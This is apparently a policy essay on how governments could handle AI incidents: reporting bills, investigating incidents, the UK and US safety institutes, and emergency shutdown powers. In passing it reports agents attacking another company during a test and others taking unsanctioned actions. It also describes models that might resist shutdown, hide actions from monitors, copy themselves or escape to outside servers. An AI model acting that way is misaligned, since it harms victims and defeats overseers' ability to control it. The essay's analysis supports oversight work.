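Companies will write more frankly if they don't expect their reports to be published or used against them in court. The federal bill offers much of this reassurance. It would exempt reports from federal, state and local disclosure laws. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it. The bill makes exceptions for responding to a danger and for enforcing the reporting duty. A company would also remain liable for the incident if somebody could prove the case from other evidence.

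The ban on using reports in court is probably justified because it encourages candour, but the ban on using them to regulate is harder to defend. If five reports showed that a company's test environments kept failing in the same way, officials could respond to the danger but might not be able to set a rule for that company to prevent another failure. A narrower ban on using a report to punish a company for the event described would keep most of the benefit.

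Secrecy can also keep information from government officials who need it. Some state laws restrict how officials can share companies' assessments of their internal models, and Arnold and Llerena object that a national security warning would be of little use if it stayed inside an Illinois agency. They point to Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. The United States could use this provision to learn what companies have told EU regulators. Officials should also be able to tell other companies about a software flaw without naming the one that reported it.

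Employees need separate protection, since confidentiality for a company doesn't protect someone who disagrees with its decision not to report. SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only certain safety staff. California's November plan would extend the state's protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. Contractors do much of the testing, and former employees are often the first willing to talk.

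### Who can change the list, and how quickly

Nobody who wrote SB 53 in 2025 seems to have expected that hundreds of agents would attack another company during a test. The next serious incident may not fit a list written in 2026 either. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have a narrow power to adjust the list, partly to remove events that have become well understood. Companies might object that an agency could keep enlarging their duties without a legislative vote, and that they need to know in advance what to monitor. Most of these concerns would be addressed if additions required a short comment period and expired unless the legislature confirmed them.

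A rulemaking power can also delay a law for years, as happened with cybersecurity. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, the year after the attack on Colonial Pipeline. It requires companies in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. But the duty begins only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule saying who must report and what. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 that would have covered more than 300,000 organisations, many of which complained that it was too broad and overlapped with other rules. The agency missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and set a new target of May 2026. Even on that timetable, companies would have had no duty to report until more than four years after the law passed.

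The AI Incident Reporting Act has the same weakness. The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models and developers it covers, because the bill names no companies and sets no threshold for computing power. Until then, nobody would have to report. If Congress had passed the bill on the day Moran introduced it, the Secretary would have had until late December 2026, long after the July attack. The list of developers is far shorter than CISA's list of organisations, so the work should go faster, but an administration that disliked the law could delay it. A safer draft would include a default list of events and a default threshold, such as California's 10^26 operations, in the statute. The duty to report would then start on a fixed date, even if the agency had not finished its rules.

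### The power to investigate

A reporting law works better if somebody can check the reports, and California has little ability to do so. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but finding out what happened through a lawsuit is slow.

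The independent investigation of the July attack depended on OpenAI's consent. According to Mission Local, the company limited METR and Redwood Research to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem, so they learned a great deal about the agents but much less about the company. They could reasonably accept those terms because the alternative was probably no outside investigation, but a government should not have to accept such limits.

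The federal bill would allow the Secretary to demand records, question people under oath and impose penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. These powers are much stronger than those of Cal OES. However, the bill grants the powers over records and testimony to determine whether a company has complied with the reporting law. A company could argue that they don't extend to why a model behaved as it did, or whether its test environment was adequate. One more sentence in the bill could settle this by allowing the Secretary to investigate the causes of any incident that a company reported or should have reported.

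Companies can fairly object to this power because investigators would see trade secrets and details of unfixed weaknesses, and engineers would spend time answering questions instead of repairing the fault. Limiting full investigations to the few most serious events each year would limit these burdens. The investigators would also need to understand how companies train and test these models, and very few people in government do.

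## Placing the technical institute, and what the renamings of 2025 changed

Companies write their own incident reports, so an official who can't test the model has to take the company's word for what happened. OpenAI's first explanation of the July attack was wrong, and only people who could read the agents' records could correct it. Checking the end result is often not enough. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who looks only at the booking may see a success, even if the agent made a huge mistake along the way.

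Outside evaluators can read such records, but the company usually chooses them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is slightly overstated, because the British and American governments also test models, though they too need the companies' consent. Still, a company can't drop a public institute the way it can drop a contractor. An institute can also compare competing companies' models and draw on classified information.

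Without a strong institute, people improvise other ways to assess AI incidents. In November 2026, more than two dozen members of the US House of Representatives joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the caucus plans to assess the causes of AI incidents rapidly by calling on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. This is a reasonable stopgap, but assessing an incident still requires someone to run the model.

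### What a technical institute needs

Staff are the hardest thing to get. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a House committee in July that people who can test advanced models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could recruit them for "tours of duty", FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports. The federal government's Tech Force, a wider scheme for hiring technologists, had brought in only 10 employees about six months after its launch, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

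The staff then need access to models, ideally before release and without the usual safeguards. If testers ask the public version of a model to plan cyberattacks, they mostly learn how often it refuses. Testing a version without safeguards shows them what the model could do for someone who had found a way around those safeguards.

Some tests also need secure facilities. To judge whether a model gives real help with a nerve agent, evaluators may have to compare its answers with classified knowledge, which they can't do on an ordinary office network. Hacking tests need strong isolation, as the July attack showed.

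The institute's findings must also reach someone who has to consider them, which is the purpose of a legal mandate. The American institute has been weakest in this area.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a review of 24 countries led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The review used only public information up to 31 August 2026, so it would have missed a classified AI laboratory, though few of these countries are likely to have one.

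### The UK drops "safety", February 2025

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the first international AI Safety Summit. Its original task was to explore all the risks of advanced AI, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme possibility of people losing control of AI completely.

On 14 February 2025, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the risks the institute would concentrate on, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the interior ministry, and closer ties with military scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. It would no longer focus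 on bias or freedom of speech.

Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". That can't be entirely true, because the institute had just dropped two topics. But Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start and had built a team to evaluate serious risks to the public. If he was right, the new name described what most of the staff were already doing.

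The announcement did not mention loss of control. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) addressed it in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees his department. He warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing both open and closed models, wherever they came from.

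The letter also said that Kyle's department would continue the work on bias through a scheme that funds ways of reducing discrimination and through its programme on AI assurance. Neither is a laboratory that can test a frontier model. This matters little for spotting warning shots, but the government would lack the institute's expertise on bias if it had to investigate the kind of breach of fundamental rights that the EU's AI Act covers.

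The institute's legal position stayed the same. Ministers created and renamed it by executive decision, and it still has no regulatory powers. The government used the announcement to publicise a separate agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Another unit negotiated that agreement, but the same government tests Anthropic's models, and a minister who wants the company's help with growth may not welcome a damaging test result.

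### The US institute becomes CAISI, June 2025

The American institute was also set up in November 2023, under President Biden's executive order on AI, and placed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency in the Commerce Department. According to the Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its first aims were to assess risks, publish safety benchmarks and run a consortium on responsible AI. It signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024.

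President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, but the institute stayed open. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security, though the institute had never had the power to regulate anyone, and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Carvao (2025) found the statement somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick also promised that AI systems would remain secure by national security standards. Carvao described the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

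The US Department of Commerce's new list of tasks for CAISI kept much of the testing. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden flaws in other countries' systems, track the international competition in AI, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The last task fits badly with the others, because an institute that defends American products abroad has a reason to keep quiet about their faults.

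The American list has no equivalent of Kyle's warning about the models themselves. It mentions covert and malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems, but no adversary was behind the July attack.

After the renaming, Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes them as renegotiated versions of earlier partnerships. The agreements allow tests before and after a model's release and support work in classified environments. The centre reported in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied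 versions with fewer safeguards or none.

### The international network

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have tested the same models, partly to find out why laboratories get different results. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator.

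All three bodies dropped "safety" from their names within ten months. The network's new name describes methods that every member can agree on, whatever its government thinks of safety as a political cause. For a country with no frontier developer, shared methods are probably the cheapest way to learn to interpret a company's test results. But the network can't make a company let in a small country's testers, and a member that has stopped publishing has less to share.

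### Whether the change of name gutted the work

Critics thought that both governments were abandoning safety. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, argued in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* that Britain was turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence and national security, although such systems have security weaknesses. Others saw continuity. The advocacy group ARI, quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described CAISI as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

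The British evidence mostly suggests that the institute's work continued after the renaming, at least on the most serious risks. Kyle described the work with military scientists as a way to assess dangerous scientific capabilities, which is different from helping the armed forces to adopt AI. The institute has continued to test frontier models and has studied their behaviour as well as their misuse. It also recorded the nineteen cases, described earlier, of agents taking unsanctioned action, which suggests that "security" still covers more than criminals and hostile states.

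The British institute also seems to find more vulnerabilities than its American counterpart. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 about tests of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. These listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. The comparison isn't conclusive, because CAISI may have given its findings to the companies or to other agencies in private, but the gap in resources makes a real difference plausible. Transformer put the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times, while the Associated Press put the ratio of budgets at about eight to one. Much of the difference between the two funding estimates comes from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, that raised CAISI's funding for 2026 to about $15 million.

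In the United States, CAISI's first year under the new name also looked like continuity. The budget and the parent agency were the same, testing continued, and Paul Christiano, a respected researcher who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, was still head of AI safety in mid-2026. The serious damage came later, without another change of name:

- In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reports that this was partly because he had worked at Anthropic, which the administration disliked.
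- In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the new testing agreements, and gave no reason.
- In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.
- Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the director of NIST was also running the centre as acting head.

The most revealing case was the government's decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through export controls, the kind of urgent decision for which a government keeps a technical institute. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, and CAISI had apparently tested the model a few days earlier. But according to Transformer, the outcome came from a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the evaluations had little influence.

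After the attack on Hugging Face, CAISI continued to keep a low profile on safety testing, even as companies disclosed their models' part in cyberattacks, according to the Associated Press. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing.

By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is even less informative about its work than the second. On 29 September Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that for now both terms have the same legal meaning and that the order doesn't change any statute.

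The new names were poor predictors of what followed. Both governments moved towards security in 2025, but by late 2026 Britain had an active institute, while the United States had a small group of capable people whose findings hardly anyone outside government could read. Funding explains part of the difference, and political support probably explains more. The security framing helped both institutes survive new governments that might otherwise have closed them, but the American institute survived without gaining influence.

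### Executive decision or statute

Creating an institute by executive decision is quick. The UK had one working within months, and ministers could change its priorities without waiting for Parliament. The institute had already survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024. It shows that a technical body can be effective without a statute as long as ministers want its advice, though a later government could still close it without a vote in Parliament.

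On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which would give CAISI a statutory basis and authorise $20 million a year, twice the centre's regular budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) identifies the bill's sponsor as Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Obernolte thinks the right figure is closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI needed. Transformer's sources also pointed to a House rule that prevented the committee from authorising more than $20 million.

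The larger sum first appeared in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. It would establish CAISI in law with $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). At $100 million a year, the centre would have a slightly larger budget than the British institute. The draft would also preempt some state laws. Democratic opposition to that part made the whole package unlikely to pass, so Obernolte and Trahan tried to advance pieces of it separately.

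Congress would still have to include the authorised $100 million in its yearly spending bills, and it could provide less. CAISI would also supervise the audits that the draft requires of large developers, but those requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. CAISI could therefore remain in law after losing both its extra money and its main new job, and it would have to argue for both in the same year.

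In 2026, a law that merely described CAISI's existing work would have stopped the White House from abolishing CAISI, but the White House didn't try to. The law would not have kept Burns in his job, made the administration publish the assessments, or made anyone read them before restricting Mythos. Congress has already seen that a body can exist in law with almost no staff, as happened with OPPR, the White House pandemic office.

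Three additions would make the statute more useful. Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary of each assessment within a set time, leaving out classified details. It could require the Commerce Secretary, except in emergencies, to obtain a written assessment before restricting a model or lifting a restriction. And it could set a fixed term for the director, although this is the weakest of the three because US courts have been limiting Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal. The assessment requirement matters most, because it would give other officials a regular reason to use CAISI and to notice if it had no staff.

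H.R. 9363 lapses if both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and the bill should have a reasonable chance if someone reintroduces it, since every member of a Republican-led committee supported it.

### A standards agency or a security service

NIST writes technical standards and cannot punish companies, so they can work with it fairly openly. It normally publishes its methods, which lets other scientists find mistakes. But a standards agency is organizationally far from the people who handle emergencies, and NIST's parent department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with telling a successful American company that its product is dangerous.

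The government has already given part of the job to security agencies. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 5 June, put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of secure deployment of frontier models, with NIST among those they consult. One task was to create a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models by 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Washington Technology reports that the NSA, after consulting other agencies, will use classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

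The NSA has secure laboratories, experienced hackers and a direct line to senior officials, all of which CAISI lacks. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so if a model finds a new weakness in widely used software, the agency may prefer to exploit it quietly, while hospitals and banks would want to know at once. Its classified results would be of little use to a state office such as Cal OES or to a victim such as Hugging Face. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

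Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI out of NIST, and H.R. 9363 would order a study of doing so. The Department of Energy is perhaps the strongest candidate, since it has experience with national security work and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The defence and diplomacy departments also have useful expertise, but they would probably steer the centre towards their own concerns.

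The British arrangement avoids much of this dilemma because the institute sits in a civilian science ministry but works closely with the security services. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI formally has some of the same connections, through classified testing and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. For a government starting from nothing, a civilian institute with security-cleared staff and the right to use classified laboratories is the better design. Moving an existing institute is riskier, because specialists who can easily find other work may leave during the reorganisation.

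### Voluntary or compulsory access

Both institutes test models only because companies let them, and this voluntary arrangement has worked better than one might expect. A company gets free expert testing and some reassurance before a release. It may also share more with an institute that can't fine it, as pilots do with NASA. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to require its engineers to be helpful in explaining why the model behaves strangely.

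Consent is least reliable after an incident, when the company has lawyers, angry customers and possibly a lawsuit to think about. After the July attack, a government institute with only a voluntary agreement could have faced much the same limits as METR and Redwood Research. If a company and the government quarrel, the company may also stop cooperating, or the government may stop asking it to.

The two approaches can be combined. Routine testing could remain voluntary, while a reportable incident would give the institute a legal right to access the model, logs and test environment for a limited period. The EU AI Office's power to evaluate general-purpose models itself is already close to the compulsory part.

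The Obernolte–Trahan draft takes a less direct approach. It would require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. CAISI would license and oversee the auditors. This would spread the work beyond a small government staff, but it would also make CAISI something like a regulator, which might make companies more guarded in voluntary tests. The auditors would still depend on the companies for their fees, and CAISI would need enough testers of its own to repeat some of the audits.

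### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and none comes from the Commerce Department.

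The Force coordinates policy and doesn't test models, so it is no substitute for CAISI. Its charter gives it 120 days to write a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The report should therefore be ready in early 2027. It is also expected to consider whether AI companies should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to get past safeguards. The Force's work could then be extended or transferred, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

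The formal relationship between the two bodies is unclear. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article doesn't name. Some people think this could bring the centre more prominence and money, and it might. The decision on Mythos showed how little a testing body can achieve when nobody near the president listens to it. But critics fear that the White House could soften findings that embarrass a favoured company, and outsiders can't check for this while the assessments stay unpublished.

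Trahan objected that the Force lacks a lasting strategy backed by Congress. A task force with a deadline doesn't need to last if a permanent body takes over its work. If the Force recommends a duty to report incidents, someone will have to read the reports and test the models involved. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but with no permanent director and $10 million a year, it could examine only a few cases properly.

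## Preparing emergency powers and response plans

An institute such as CAISI can tell officials what a model can do, but it can't make a company switch the model off. In a crisis, somebody has to declare an emergency, get information from the company, restrict or shut down the model if necessary, and tell the public and other governments what is happening. This may all have to happen within hours or days, and American law doesn't clearly assign these jobs to anyone when the danger comes from an AI model.

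### What the US government can do now

According to The Future Society's *AI security policy*, governments have plans for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, but no federal plan covers an AI system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Officials have had to use powers meant for other purposes, such as the export controls on Mythos and Fable. Those controls govern who abroad may receive American technology, so they would be poorly suited to stopping a model misbehaving inside a company's own data centre.

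The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a short section on incident response. It recommends that NIST and CAISI work with industry on standards and equipment for response teams, that CISA add AI to the playbooks federal agencies follow after a cyberattack, and that agencies and companies share information about weaknesses in AI systems. The most visible step in this direction is probably the set of voluntary practices for incidents during training that three federal agencies published after the visa applications came to light. Better playbooks would help an agency deal with an attack on its own systems, but they give it no power over the company that built the model.

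### The 2024 case for planning ahead

Wasil and colleagues worked through three imagined emergencies. In one, a company loses control of a model that is speeding up its AI research. In another, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model. In the third, people bypass the safeguards of a model that anyone can download, and use it to develop a biological weapon. For each emergency, the researchers asked whether the government would detect the danger, the warning would reach senior officials, and those officials could respond.

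Planners can easily overlook the need to get a warning to the right person. A junior official might receive an alarming report and not know whom to call. A senior official might dismiss the report because they don't understand why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security. OpenAI's warning in May stalled in much the same way.

For the loss-of-control emergency, Wasil and colleagues recommended three steps in the first 48 hours: halt further development of the model, secure its weights, and bring together AI and national security experts. Someone would need the power to order the halt, and no federal statute clearly provides it. Wasil and colleagues also expected that the United States might later nationalise this kind of research and seek an agreement with China, but those are much larger claims, and the plan for the first two days doesn't depend on them.

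The paper recommended prevention for the other two emergencies, because nobody can take back a model's weights once others have copies. An emergency power is therefore most useful early, while one company still controls every copy of the model.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes a different way to decide when an emergency has begun. Before releasing a frontier system to the public, its developer would write a "national security case" arguing that the system doesn't threaten national security. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. The developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment and demand access to investigate the cause. This definition could cover failures that nobody had thought to list. But a model still in testing, like one of those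 in the July attack, might not have a case yet.

### Proposals for British emergency powers

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Preparing for AI security incidents*, which made 34 proposals for the British government's long-delayed AI bill. According to TIME, the proposals would let ministers compel technology companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models in an emergency. Companies would have to report serious AI security incidents, and officials would hold regular exercises. Whittaker quotes the Centre's finding that the government lacks the powers it would need in a crisis in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

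Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that ministers would otherwise have to rely on laws that are 20 or 50 years old. He said they might pull these levers and find them "not really attached to anything". The younger law is presumably the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency. The Act is broad, but ministers would have to work out how to apply it to a foreign software company during the emergency.

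Shaffer Shane assumes that Britain won't closely regulate the models, and that companies will release more dangerous models more widely than he would like. His proposals therefore focus on the consequences. A power to restrict access would help if people in Britain were using a chatbot to plan an attack. It would do much less against escaped agents on American servers, because the model would keep running even if ministers blocked British users.

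Meanwhile, the government has been working on defences against cyberattacks. POST, Parliament's research office for science, notes that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had reached report stage in the House of Commons in May 2026. In July, MLex reported that the government planned a National Cyber Action Plan, partly because frontier AI had made attacks faster and larger. Both should help the organisations that attackers target, but the government would still need powers over the company whose model is carrying out an attack.

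### China's emergency plan

China's national emergency plan, released in February 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that need "mass monitoring and prevention", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). By contrast, Wasil and colleagues found in 2024 that the United States' National Preparedness Report, which assesses how ready the country is for major threats, did not mention AI.

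In September 2025, TC260, a Chinese standards committee, issued more detailed guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what companies should do in four phases: preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. China's emergency law uses the same phases for natural disasters and epidemics, so local officials already know them.

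The AI part is less developed than this suggests. Zhang and colleagues found that Chinese AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. They recommend that regulators require companies to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model reaches a set threshold. They compare this to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. These requirements would make an emergency less likely, but officials would still need to know who could stop a model if prevention failed.

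### The federal Kill Switch bill

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Lieu said companies had no legal duty to maintain a way to shut down their own systems, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would create that duty and let the Department of Homeland Security issue emergency orders through CISA.

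The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earn at least $500 million a year. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the events that would allow the department to act, including a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring systems, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also qualify.

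The department would have to choose a measure proportionate to the danger. It could order a company to limit access, reduce the model's computing power or disable one capability before it ordered a full shutdown. The company would carry out the order itself, preserve the weights and records, and confirm what it had done. Officials could inspect the site to check. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, which is about two weeks' revenue from the system for the smallest company covered.

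The bill has two weaknesses that matter in the first hours of an incident. Companies would have 15 days to report one, so the department could have an emergency power without knowing that it needed to use it. The bill also applies only to systems that companies offer to others, and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the law might not have covered the event that prompted it.

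In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, and he will join the House Democratic leadership in January.

### California's proposed shutdown order

California's November plan would first require developers to prepare for a shutdown. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, companies would work with cloud providers on ways to stop training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access. Independent specialists would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

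UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, Al Bayan and CalMatters describe how an order would work:

1. **Evidence.** State officials would need evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of the model.
2. **The developer's failure to act.** The developer has the first responsibility to contain the problem. The state would step in only if the developer refused or was unable to do so.
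3. **Immediate effect.** The developer would have to obey the order at once.
4. **Court review.** The developer could challenge the order and ask a court to suspend it temporarily. The order would stay in force while the court considered the challenge.
5. **Least restrictive measure.** Officials would have to choose the mildest measure that would remove the threat, so a full shutdown would be a last resort.
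6. **Lifting the order.** The state would withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed.
7. **Investigation.** Cal OES would investigate after every order, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

California has no such power today. The legislature would have to pass a bill, which Governor-elect Becerra supports. Its drafters would need to decide how strong the evidence must be before officials can act. UA.News describes the standard as "compelling evidence", which might be hard to assemble in a few hours when most of it is on the company's computers. A standard of "credible evidence" would let officials act sooner, but they would make more mistakes.

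The Governor of California also proposes letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Because this danger is slower, officials could use the power over months, and it would need its own evidence and procedure.

### Objections to a shutdown power

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the proposals for leaving it unclear who orders a shutdown, what gets shut off and when that is justified. California's answers are fairly specific but don't address every objection.

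A government could use the power against a company it dislikes. This is plausible, since the White House removed CAISI's director partly because he had worked at Anthropic. The threat of a shutdown order might be enough to make a company agree to unrelated demands. Court review helps, but if an order takes effect immediately, the company may lose customers before a judge reviews it. Requiring the order to end when the danger has passed doesn't help much either, because the officials who issued it decide when that is. A better safeguard would be for every order to expire after a few days unless a court extended it. The backlash against health powers after COVID-19 is another reason for a short limit. Officials could also be required to publish a written technical assessment soon after issuing an order, with sensitive details removed.

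A shutdown may also be technically difficult, or come too late. According to Al Bayan, the California report acknowledges that it is hard to disable models already running on independent outside servers. No order can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and a person running the kind of worm that researchers demonstrated in Toronto in June would ignore a shutdown order. An order could still reach the most capable models of OpenAI and Anthropic, which run on computers that the companies or their cloud providers control. For released weights, governments have to rely on safeguards before release and on helping likely victims defend themselves.

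Switching off a widely used model can do harm, because hospitals and businesses may have built it into their daily work. To limit that harm, the federal bill would let officials require a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The earlier version would help only if it didn't have the same fault.

Some people will ask why one state should decide whether a model used around the world keeps running. California could order a company based there to act, but the servers might be in Texas or Ireland, and the Pentagon might be using the model. Federal officials might want to keep the model running under observation while the state wanted it off. California's best reply is that Congress hasn't given anyone else the job. A state law could defer to a federal agency with equivalent powers once that agency takes over a case, much as SB 53 already accepts equivalent federal reporting rules.

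The most serious objection to emergency powers is that officials will have to act before they understand what happened, and in July even OpenAI didn't understand. But to stop agents from attacking a company, officials need to know only that the attack is happening and which model is responsible, not why. The amount of evidence required should depend on how much harm the measure could do. Reasonable suspicion might be enough to pause an unreleased model for two days, since that would mostly delay its developer's research, but cutting off a product that millions of people use should require much more. Officials should also be able to reverse a mistake as quickly as the FDA did with hydroxychloroquine.

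A shutdown power could also discourage companies from reporting if they think a report will lead to an order to stop selling their model. California reduces this risk by allowing an order only after the developer has failed to contain the problem, so a company that acts and reports promptly should never receive one.

### Speaking to other governments and the public

If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company in July, officials in Beijing would have seen a sophisticated attack from an American company's computers and gone several days without an explanation. They could reasonably have suspected the US government.

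After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported. China's statement called the talks the "China–U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November.

A channel is useful only if people are ready to send the necessary information through it. In the imagined case above, Washington would need to tell Beijing quickly that the attack came from a failed test, which computers were involved and what the company was doing to stop it. US government lawyers and intelligence agencies would have to approve sharing that much, and the company would have to supply the facts. The two governments could agree now on a standard first message and on levels of severity, perhaps starting from the four in China's guidelines.

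Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements for AI so that governments don't have to negotiate from scratch in a crisis, when they have little time. It also recommends diplomatic back-channels and technical networks that connect experts with policymakers. These measures would matter to many countries besides China, because an escaped AI agent can rent a server almost anywhere.

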